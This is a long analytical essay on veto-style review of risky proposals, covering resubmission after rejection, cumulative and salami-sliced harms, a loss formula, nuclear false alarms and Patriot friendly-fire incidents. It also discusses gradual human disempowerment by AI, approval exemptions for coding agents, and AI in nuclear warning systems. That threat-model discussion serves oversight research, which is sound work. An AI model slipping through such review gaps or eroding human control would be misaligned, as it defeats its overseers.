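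Keeping a record of past refusals makes better use of the evidence. At NeurIPS, the organisers accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the reviews revealed a fatal flaw, which led them to reject four papers that one committee had accepted. Zhang and colleagues find that a memory of past reviews mainly reduces reviewing effort without making the accepted papers worse, though the reduction is sometimes small. But a reviewer who sees an earlier refusal may copy it without looking properly, so one false rejection can count against a good plan for years.

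Raising the burden of proof after each refusal is plausible because the proposer has had more chances to get lucky. But McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, finds that the best approval threshold can fall over time. In that model, an agent conducts costly experiments and can give up, so a lower threshold keeps useful research going. If the agent has private information, the best rule may include a fast track with a low initial threshold that jumps up when the fast track expires. A lower threshold makes sense for someone who pays for real tests and reports them all, while someone who resubmits the same plan hoping for a careless reader should face a higher one. At the very least, a refusal shouldn't shift the burden onto the reviewer, as happened to Thiokol's engineers.

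A cooling-off period limits how often a rejected plan can return. With a miss rate of 1%, a plan resubmitted every week has a 50% chance of acceptance within 16 months, while one resubmitted every year takes 69 years to reach the same chance. Delay also gives people time to gather evidence and consult those who objected. The two Nice votes were 16 months apart, as were the two Lisbon votes, while Thiokol reversed its advice in half an hour. But good plans have to wait as well, which is a serious objection when the plan is a vaccine or a flood barrier.

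Repeated rejection can be evidence that a plan is ruinous. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is ruinous, and a reviewer independently rejects 99% of ruinous plans and 5% of harmless ones on each attempt. After one rejection, the chance that the plan is ruinous is about 2%. After two it is 28%, and after three it is 89%. If the reviewer then accepts the plan on the fourth attempt, the chance is still about 1 in 13, compared with about 1 in 95,000 if the reviewer had accepted it on the first. Anyone who sees only the latest verdict would treat both acceptances alike.

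These figures apply only to an unchanged plan and independent reviews. If the reviewer rejects a plan three times for the same mistaken reason, the second and third refusals add no information, and the chance of ruin stays at 2%. The proposer's persistence is harder to interpret, because people who know their plan is good have a reason to keep trying, and so do people who will profit even if it fails.

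## Harms that no single rejection prevents

Limits on resubmission protect against repeated attempts to get a ruinous plan approved. But disaster can still happen even if the reviewer never approves a ruinous plan. A hundred plans that are each acceptable may together do unacceptable harm, a dangerous action may never reach the reviewer, and rejecting a plan may itself cause harm.

### Small steps that add up

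In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane when they could. In 1959 the line closed for lack of revenue, to the dismay of its commuters. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts how the economist Alfred Kahn used the case in 1966 to explain the "tyranny of small decisions". Travellers had only chosen how to make their next journey, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to lose the railway. Kahn wrote that if 100 consumers each choose an option and the market responds with a decision 100 times as large, they might have voted against that large decision.

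A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time can approve a group of proposals that together do more harm than good. Suppose a lake can absorb 80 tonnes of fertiliser a year, and anything more kills its fish, a loss of 1,000 units. A hundred farms apply to expand, each adding one tonne and gaining half a unit. Each application is far below the limit, so a reviewer who judges each by itself approves them all. The lake then receives 100 tonnes and its fish die, a loss of 1,000 units against the farms' total gain of 50.

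The reviewer could solve this by keeping a running total, approving 80 farms and refusing the other 20, for a gain of 40 units. The buildup is harder to stop when different people make the decisions. If 100 reviewers each handle one farm and 99 approve theirs, the single refusal still leaves 99 tonnes in the lake and the fish die. That refusal gives up half a unit and saves nothing, although 20 refusals together would give up 10 units and save 1,000. As with Newton and Leibniz, measuring one person's contribution at a time is misleading.

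Authority is often divided in this way. In a handbook on cumulative effects, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality cites a report that decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

### Salami tactics

Proposers can also divide a plan on purpose. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, which he compared to slicing salami. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, suggested that a child must have invented the method. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight. Borders have the same weakness, because no country goes to war the first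 time a few drunken soldiers wander across.

Schelling doubted that anyone could define a commitment precisely enough to leave no loopholes. He thought a reputation for occasionally overreacting might help, like a booby trap placed at random. If each small step has a 5% chance of provoking a full response, someone who takes 100 steps has a 0.6% chance of avoiding one. A reviewer could use the same idea by stopping at random to examine the whole series of plans, rather than refusing plans at random, which would block good ones.

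### Rules on cumulative effects

American environmental law tried to make agencies track the combined effects of separate actions. Rules issued in 1978 defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010).

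Many agencies analyzed cumulative effects badly. The Council's handbook describes a study of 89 short environmental assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies wrote about 45,000 short assessments in a typical year and only 450 full impact statements, so the small decisions whose effects were most likely to accumulate got the least analysis.

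The federal government has since withdrawn the rules through the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect in January 2026. In February the Department of the Interior dropped its own requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, a change that would speed up most approvals, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

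Ireland had a similar problem because it required an environmental assessment only for projects above a fixed area, such as 70 hectares for new forest and 100 for land reclamation. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) sets out the European Commission's case against these limits. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey had found 59 new reclamation sites that covered 256 hectares in total but averaged just over four hectares each. Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved that anyone was abusing the limits, and that a theoretical possibility of abuse did not make them unlawful.

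The Court sided with the Commission. Ignoring cumulative effects could let every project of a certain type escape assessment, according to the ruling's text on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. Ireland then lowered its limits for forestry and peat extraction, according to a summary on the Land Portal.

A lower limit makes it harder to avoid assessment by dividing a project, but doesn't prevent it. Under the 70-hectare rule, 30 separate developers could have planted all 2,097 hectares of the Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog, without an assessment. With a limit of 10 hectares, it would have taken 210 developers.

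### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future through many small changes. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy and vote. Replacing one worker, adviser or official with a capable machine may be sensible, but many such replacements would leave institutions with less reason to serve human interests. Losses of influence in one area would also speed up losses in others. The loss of control could be permanent even if no machine ever tried to seize power, and a reviewer might find no reason to reject any of the replacements.

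*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that decentralisation offers safety. It points out that a lone individual could never resist a society united against them, but societies seldom unite in this way, and AI systems in China and America are likewise unlikely to collude against people. This is a good reply to fears of a conspiracy, but harms can accumulate without collusion, as they did with the hundred farms.

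*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger objection, which is that people would still own the capital when machines did all the work, so they would receive the income. As long as the machines served their owners' interests, it is more likely that a few people would hold most of the power. That would be bad for everyone else, but it wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole.

The same essay argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that change on this scale would provoke. Both points apply to slow harms in general, and are persuasive where people can see the total rising and reverse it. But there is no such warning in the lake, where the fish are healthy at 80 tonnes and dead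 at 81. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a repeated loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists lagging indicators as one way sensing fails.

Not everyone agrees that the combined effect would be harmful. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an online post about the research, Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it.

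### Actions that nobody reviews

A reviewer who had to examine every action would not examine any of them carefully, so most systems exempt routine actions. The former American rules on environmental review allowed "categorical exclusions", which the Council on Environmental Quality defined as classes of action with no significant effect, individually or cumulatively. In OpenAI's illustration, its coding agent also needed no approval for most actions.

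The share of disastrous actions that skip review matters more than the share of all actions that do. A system that exempts nine in ten actions may be safe if those actions can't do serious damage. If 5% of the ruinous plans in the thousand-plan example skip review, the expected loss is at least 50 units per plan, even if the reviewer catches all the others.

Exemptions based on size can also let harmful projects through. In 1989 Ireland exempted peat extraction on less than 50 hectares. The Commission told the Court that new machinery had transformed small-scale extraction, and that small producers' output had grown considerably since 1980. The country had at least 49 peat companies, yet no peat project had ever led to an assessment. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, which a government report had earmarked for a network of nature reserves, extraction began in 1994 on an area below the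 limit. By 1996, when someone first asked whether it needed an assessment, it covered more than 50 hectares. The Commission described the effects of extracting peat as irreversible.

Exempting actions from approval is safer when they can't cause a disaster than when they just haven't caused one yet. A program that can write only to a temporary folder can't delete a company's main database. A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety unless it is extremely long. Codex users who pre-approved every command beginning with "python" had neither assurance, because such a command can do almost anything.

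### When refusing is the harmful choice

In the example, rejecting a plan leaves things as they were, but in other cases things are already getting worse. Schelling observed that a blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, and that it has no definite moment when it becomes a catastrophe.

Suppose a besieged city can settle at a loss of 100 units. If it holds out, it loses 1 unit on the first day, 2 on the second and so on. Each morning a reviewer compares the settlement with one more day of siege. Another day of siege is the smaller loss until the hundredth day, so the reviewer refuses for 99 days and the city loses 4,950 units. Each refusal lost the city less that day than settling would have, but together the refusals lost it far more than settling at the start. The reviewer should have compared the settlement with the total loss from continuing to refuse.

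The Council on Environmental Quality's handbook says that agencies must include a "no-action alternative" when they compare options. This is useful for anyone with a veto, because it makes them work out what a refusal would lead to. But it doesn't help in a siege where nobody proposes a settlement, because even a perfect reviewer can't end the siege by rejecting proposals.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this argument to AI. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to machines that would serve human interests better could be a grave mistake. But this assumes people can tell which machines those are, and if they can't, accepting may be just as grave a mistake.

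### One formula for the whole review

The weaknesses of a veto over individual proposals fit into one formula:

expected loss per proposal = e × L × [b + (1 − b) × M] + (1 − e) × f × g

- e is the share of proposals that are disastrous, and L is the loss from each.
- b is the share of disastrous proposals that nobody reviews.
- M is the chance that a disastrous proposal eventually passes if someone does review it.
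- f is the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer rejects for good, and g is the average gain from a harmless proposal.

A perfect review would have an expected loss of zero. In the example, e is 0.001 and L is 1,000,000, so the expected loss without a review is 1,000 units per plan. If b is 5% and the reviewer misses 5% of ruinous plans (M), the bracket is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, and the loss falls to 97.5 units. If proposers can try ten times and the reviewer judges each attempt afresh, M rises to about 40% and the loss to about 431 units. False rejections add only 0.025 units if f is 5% and g is half a unit.

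The table shows how much several improvements would help, in units of loss from ruinous plans.

| Change | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 431 |
| Halve the share never reviewed | 73.8 | 416 |
| Halve the miss rate on each attempt | 73.8 | 262 |
| Halve the share of ruinous plans, or the loss from each | 48.8 | 216 |
| Allow only one attempt | – | 97.5 |

If proposers can keep trying, limiting resubmission is the most valuable change. Once they have only one attempt, missed plans and unreviewed plans matter equally. The bracket equals 1 − (1 − b)(1 − M), so b and M are interchangeable in it, and cutting the larger one by a percentage point always saves more. With ten attempts, cutting M by a point saves 9.5 units, and cutting b by a point saves about 6.

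Safer proposals and smaller losses help in every case, including when nobody reviews the plan. An organisation can reduce L by keeping backups, or by trying a change on a few users before everyone gets it. In the example, the organisation would need to do much more than halve the risk. It would give up only about half a unit per plan by refusing every plan, so even with one attempt the system is worth running only if fewer than about 1 plan in 205,000 is ruinous.

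These priorities change if rejecting a plan can be disastrous. If one harmless plan in 1,000 would prevent a loss of 1,000,000 units, g rises to about 1,000. A false rejection rate of 5% then loses an average of 50 units per plan, as much as leaving 5% of ruinous plans unreviewed.

The formula treats its factors as independent, but improving one can make another worse. Suppose an organisation cuts b from 5% to 1% by sending its reviewer many more routine requests, and fatigue doubles the miss rate to 10%. With one attempt, the loss rises from 97.5 units to 109. The factors can also drift over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models the feedback loop in gradual disempowerment, with an adviser's influence changing within the model. If a reviewer relies more and more on the proposer's advice, the miss rate may rise without the reviewer noticing.

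Using an average for L can understate the expected loss when a reviewer misses the largest disasters. Suppose nine in ten ruinous plans lose 100,000 units and the tenth loses 9,100,000, so that the average is 1,000,000. A reviewer who sees every plan and misses only the largest disasters has a miss rate of 10%, so the formula gives an expected loss of 100 units per plan, but the true figure is 910.

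The formula doesn't include accumulated harm. None of the hundred farms is disastrous by itself, so e is zero and so is the expected loss from disasters. To include it, someone has to review all the expansions as a single proposal with a net loss of 950 units.

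## Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear early warning is the best-documented case of people overruling machines when a mistake could have been catastrophic. When satellites, radars and computers indicate incoming missiles, officers have a few minutes to decide whether the warning is real. An alarm is in effect a proposal to treat the country as under attack, and declaring it false is a veto. A miss here means accepting a false alarm, and a false rejection means dismissing the warning of a real attack.

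No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. American files from 1979 and 1980 are detailed enough to show how officers decided the alarms were false, which matters more for premise 4 than that they were right.

### From duty officers to the president

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference, each involving more senior people than the last.

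| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at four command posts | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

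The routine conferences dealt with changes to the sensors, or with heat sources and other events the sensors had detected. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

Of the four threat assessment conferences, one followed a radar warning of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon in October 1979, and two followed the computer faults described below. The other followed a real launch in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired several missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of their training. The possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka.

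### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified files, indicates that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live display. Investigators could not reproduce the fault, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

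*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) includes as an attachment the account that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave President Carter. The warning went automatically to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Both also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within a minute their officers noticed that these data disagreed with the warning. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none, and the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alert. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

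By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that missile crews did and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had better access to the facts than Wright, but he was also suggesting points that would reassure Congress and the press.

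The best-known story about this alarm is probably unreliable. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told his colleague Robert Gates that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

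The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates these calls to 9 November, but the details fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and the count on one display rose from 200 missiles to 2,020. A later Archive headline gives the November figure as 1,400 and quotes Odom as finding the June conference call "eerie". Gates's explanation, an exercise tape in the computer, matches the November alarm. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged the two events. Officers rejected both alarms without involving the president, so the story is weak evidence that America came within a minute of deciding to retaliate.

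NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. It later built a test facility away from the live system, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The separate facility reduces the share of disastrous proposals in the formula for the whole review.

### A chip that turned zeros into twos

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the error, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

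The first fault, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second, on 3 June, lasted half an hour. The times below come mainly from the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

- At 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. Its officers rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch.
- Within two minutes, Strategic Air Command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When the display cleared, it told them to shut down the engines but stay on board.
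- After six minutes, the display showed 2,020 missiles.
- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200. The duty officer called a missile display conference, and the screen then showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.
- The duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. NORAD's commander confirmed this, but the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off anyway, because its procedures required it to respond to such a conference.
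- After 32 minutes the conference ended, and a minute later the bomber crews stood down.

None of the sensors had detected a missile. Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the responsible officers had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

NORAD installed a program to catch any repeat, then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault came back and the program failed to catch it. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed 2,000 land-based missiles, while those at the Pentagon showed six. Bomber crews started their engines again. The duty officers conferred two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the figures. The alert ended after 17 minutes.

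### Petrov and the levels above him

The most famous rejection of a false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

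Petrov is often described as the man who saved the world. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, although in some versions of the story he kept it from his superiors. At least three higher levels then had to assess the alarm: the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and finally the General Staff. One of them would very probably have recognised it as false.

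Even if they had all believed the alarm, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made the forces ready to retaliate. The Soviet Union did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone. It had built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with what was left. In the 1980s it was moving towards launching while an attack was still under way, but this too would have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

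So Petrov's rejection of the alarm almost certainly did not avert a nuclear war by itself, and he does not seem to have claimed that it did. It could still have been very valuable. Suppose that if he had confirmed the alarm, each of the three levels above him would have had an independent 10% chance of accepting it, and the leadership would then have had a 1% chance of launching without waiting for explosions. The chance of war would have been 1 in 100,000. If the war would have killed 500 million people, his rejection saved 5,000 lives on average. If the three levels had instead relied on his assessment and accepted or rejected the alarm together, still with a 10% chance of accepting, the chance of war would have been 1 in 1,000, and his rejection would have saved 500,000 lives on average.

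These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that the outcome difference can be very large even when the popular story is wrong, and that its size depends heavily on whether the later reviewers would have checked for themselves. Petrov knew none of this for certain, and it took courage to contradict a computer that its designers trusted more than people.

### Judgement or habit

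Brzezinski (1978) reported to Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that America had seven false alarms between 1960 and early 1978, and that NORAD's commander had "no" confidence in any of them. An officer who declared every alarm false without looking at it would also have had a perfect record. Verdicts that never vary have zero entropy. Even if each of the 147 possible threats in the table had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a real attack, correct verdicts on all of them would total only 0.027 bits.

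Decisions lower down varied more. If the four threat assessment conferences all came from those 147 cases, choosing which ones to refer upwards amounts to about 26 bits, a thousand times as many. But officers who picked four cases at random would produce the same number of bits, so this doesn't prove that they used judgement either.

The officers' reasons are better evidence. On 3 June 1980, they rejected the alarm because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and command posts were seeing different things. In a real attack the sensors would have shown missiles, so the same test could have led the officers to accept the alarm. The covariance between verdicts and hazards, which separates a careful reviewer from one who rejects everything, depends on tests like this.

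Officers also departed from the rules when the evidence warranted it. In the October 1979 case, a radar reported with high confidence that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have called a more urgent conference that included Brzezinski and Brown. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) explains that the officer considered doing so but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

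The sensors these officers monitored recorded missile launches somewhere in the world almost every day, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The officers therefore had plenty of practice at telling real launches from faults and harmless launches from threatening ones.

The command posts had no practice with a real attack, so their rate of false rejections, in which a real attack is dismissed as a false alarm, is unknown. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with an attack that began amid stray data like that of 3 June, and could not answer. Exercises tested whether the right people could reach each other, and sometimes they couldn't. Odom (1977) reported in *Ivory Item* that the Pentagon's duty officer forgot to connect the White House switchboard during a scheduled test that year.

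Nuclear false alarms are good evidence that people can reject a machine's warning under pressure, but much weaker evidence that they can spot one ruinous plan in a thousand. In the thousand-plan example, nearly every plan is harmless and the reviewer has to notice the exception. Nearly every nuclear alarm is false, so the disastrous mistake is to believe an ordinary one. The habit of expecting nothing, which makes baggage screeners miss bombs, therefore makes a warning officer less likely to start a war by mistake.

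### Why these vetoes held

The officers could check an alarm against sensors that worked in different ways. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars track the missile itself. If each had a 1% chance of missing a mass attack, independently of the other, both would miss it one time in 10,000. If an alarm had a 1% chance of being real before the check, and neither sensor showed anything, that chance would fall to about one in a million. This check worked in November and June because the faults were in the computers and communications and left the sensor data intact.

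Officers also had minutes to check, whereas air-defence crews may have only seconds. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about half an hour to reach America, though one launched from a submarine could have arrived much sooner. During the October 1979 alarm, Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The eight minutes NORAD took in November would have been too long for a missile arriving that soon, although officers had noticed the first anomalies within one minute.

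An alarm had to pass through several layers of review before it could lead to a launch, so crediting any one officer with preventing a launch is as hard as crediting one of the two redundant reviewers. Hart and Goldwater advised separating the command that decides whether an attack is happening from the command that responds. Reviewers who don't have to prepare the response are under less pressure to decide early.

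The most important safeguard was that no missile would be launched without approval, so nothing would happen by default if officers were confused, divided or out of contact. The Soviet Union weakened this safeguard in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few people in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missiles.

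American bombers had the opposite default. Until June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack and check afterwards, which was close to a stop-only veto. Starting the engines was a comparatively mild precaution, since some bombers in earlier decades had stayed in the air with nuclear weapons on board. Hart and Goldwater considered the precaution prudent because the bombers would have only a few minutes to escape an attack, and pointed out that alerting the crews did not automatically send them on nuclear missions.

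Even a precaution can be dangerous if the other side reacts to it. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter about the November alarm, partly because he had read that nobody had told Carter about it. After June, under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's officers had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors before responding.

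### What the record leaves out

If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no Senate report or declassified files about the alarm. Every surviving history therefore contains only successful vetoes, whether the risk was small or large. If the chance of accidental war had been 1% each year from 1960 to 2026, about half of all possible histories would have avoided it. At 5% a year, only about 3% would have, but historians in those histories would also find only successful vetoes.

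Survival may still be some evidence of a lower risk, because it would have been much more surprising if the annual risk were 5% than if it were 1%. People disagree about whether those who could not have observed the alternative can reason this way. Even if they can, 66 years without an accidental war are compatible with a risk of up to about 4.5% a year, by the rule used for surgical risks.

Smaller failures are less affected by this problem. People would have survived and recorded the mistaken launch of a single missile, so the absence of such launches is evidence that the safeguards worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argues that luck also played a part, because officials might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Brown counted about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches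 a year, so the chance that one would fall within a given half-hour alarm was about 1 in 300. A crisis is the greater worry because it could last for weeks and make every officer more likely to believe an alarm.

The list of false alarms is also incomplete. NORAD kept no record of equipment faults before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought faults had caused it to send out false information two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the incident of 28 May 1980 until 2012. Several false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for years. Far less is known about Soviet alarms.

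Official explanations of false alarms can be more definite than the evidence supports. The Senate report attributes the October 1979 alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the event, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made such an explanation less likely, and that the software should have recognised a falling object anyway. Without knowing why an alarm happened, nobody can be sure that the next one will be as easy to reject.

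### Promises of human control

A country can rely less on its officers' judgement by refusing to launch on a warning alone. This amounts to rejecting every alarm in advance, and the country loses little by it if enough weapons would survive to retaliate. Wright made this case for the United States in 2015. Losing all 450 of its land-based missiles would still have left about 1,050 warheads on submarines, which he considered ample to deter an attack. Defenders of launch on warning reply that the president should have every option, and that taking missiles off alert could start a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright answers that there would be no such race if the war plans no longer included launching on warning.

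Governments have instead concentrated on keeping people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over it. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) goes further, calling for human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command and communications, including any AI in it, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

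The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, but describes it as a valuable basis for further talks. The United Nations held its first meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as an informal exchange.

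The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that countries are already bringing AI into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards, and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The United States is modernising its command system. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information.

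A promise that a person will make the final decision doesn't cover this earlier stage. In June 1980, officers could reject the computer's figures because the sensor data also reached them by another route. If an AI system merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, one error could affect everything officers saw. They would still have a veto, but not the separate sensor data that officers used in 1980 to recognize the false alarm.

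## Air-defence systems that fired on friendly aircraft

The officers who dismissed the nuclear false alarms had minutes to compare separate sensors, and no missile would have launched if they had hesitated. Air-defence crews have less time, and some of their weapons fire unless someone intervenes. People had the power to prevent the shots in each of the following incidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from its own strike group and hit one.

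In these cases, the proposal is to fire at a track, the radar's record of a moving object. A miss is allowing a shot at a friendly aircraft, and a false rejection is holding fire against a real missile. False rejections can be deadly too. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software and military accidents, describes a Patriot battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in 1991 because of a timing error in its software. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

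Under the rule "reject if p > G/(G + L)", the threshold depends heavily on how many people a missile would kill. Suppose that a mistaken shot kills an aircraft's crew of two, and that a shot at a real missile always stops it. If the missile would have killed 28 people, the battery should hold fire only when the track is more than 93% likely to be friendly. If missiles kill an average of only 0.1 people each, because most of them land harmlessly, the threshold is about 5%. A battery crew can't work this out in the middle of an attack, so the rules and settings that others chose beforehand largely determine the decision.

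### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot shoots down aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps classify tracks but does not fire until an operator authorises it (required approval). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement (a stop-only veto). An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

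Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing by default made sense for Safeguard, which was built to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war. The Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where tracks are easier to misidentify. When the Army first deployed it in 1984, it told crews in official guidance not to use automatic mode.

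Crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for semi-automatic mode. Afterwards the Army came to trust automatic mode, while reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 working paper. According to Hawley, an Army investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

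He also criticises the automatic mode because it gave crews few points where they could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed Tornado ZG710 as it returned to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*.

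Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge. The Tornado's equipment failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a loss of power, and that the equipment seemed to the aircrew to be working. The aircrew therefore had no reason to warn anyone, and the battery's crew had no sign that the aircraft was British.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the crew had misidentified the Tornado while following their rules for self-defence, and that several other factors had contributed. American investigators agreed that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

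If the crew obeyed the rules, much of the fault lay with the rules and with the training and equipment the Army had provided. The British report listed the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its firing doctrine and the crew's training among the key factors. FlightGlobal adds that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of the state of its communications equipment. This seems to mean that it was working without its usual links to other units, not that it was firing automatically. The Register (2004) describes the American troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

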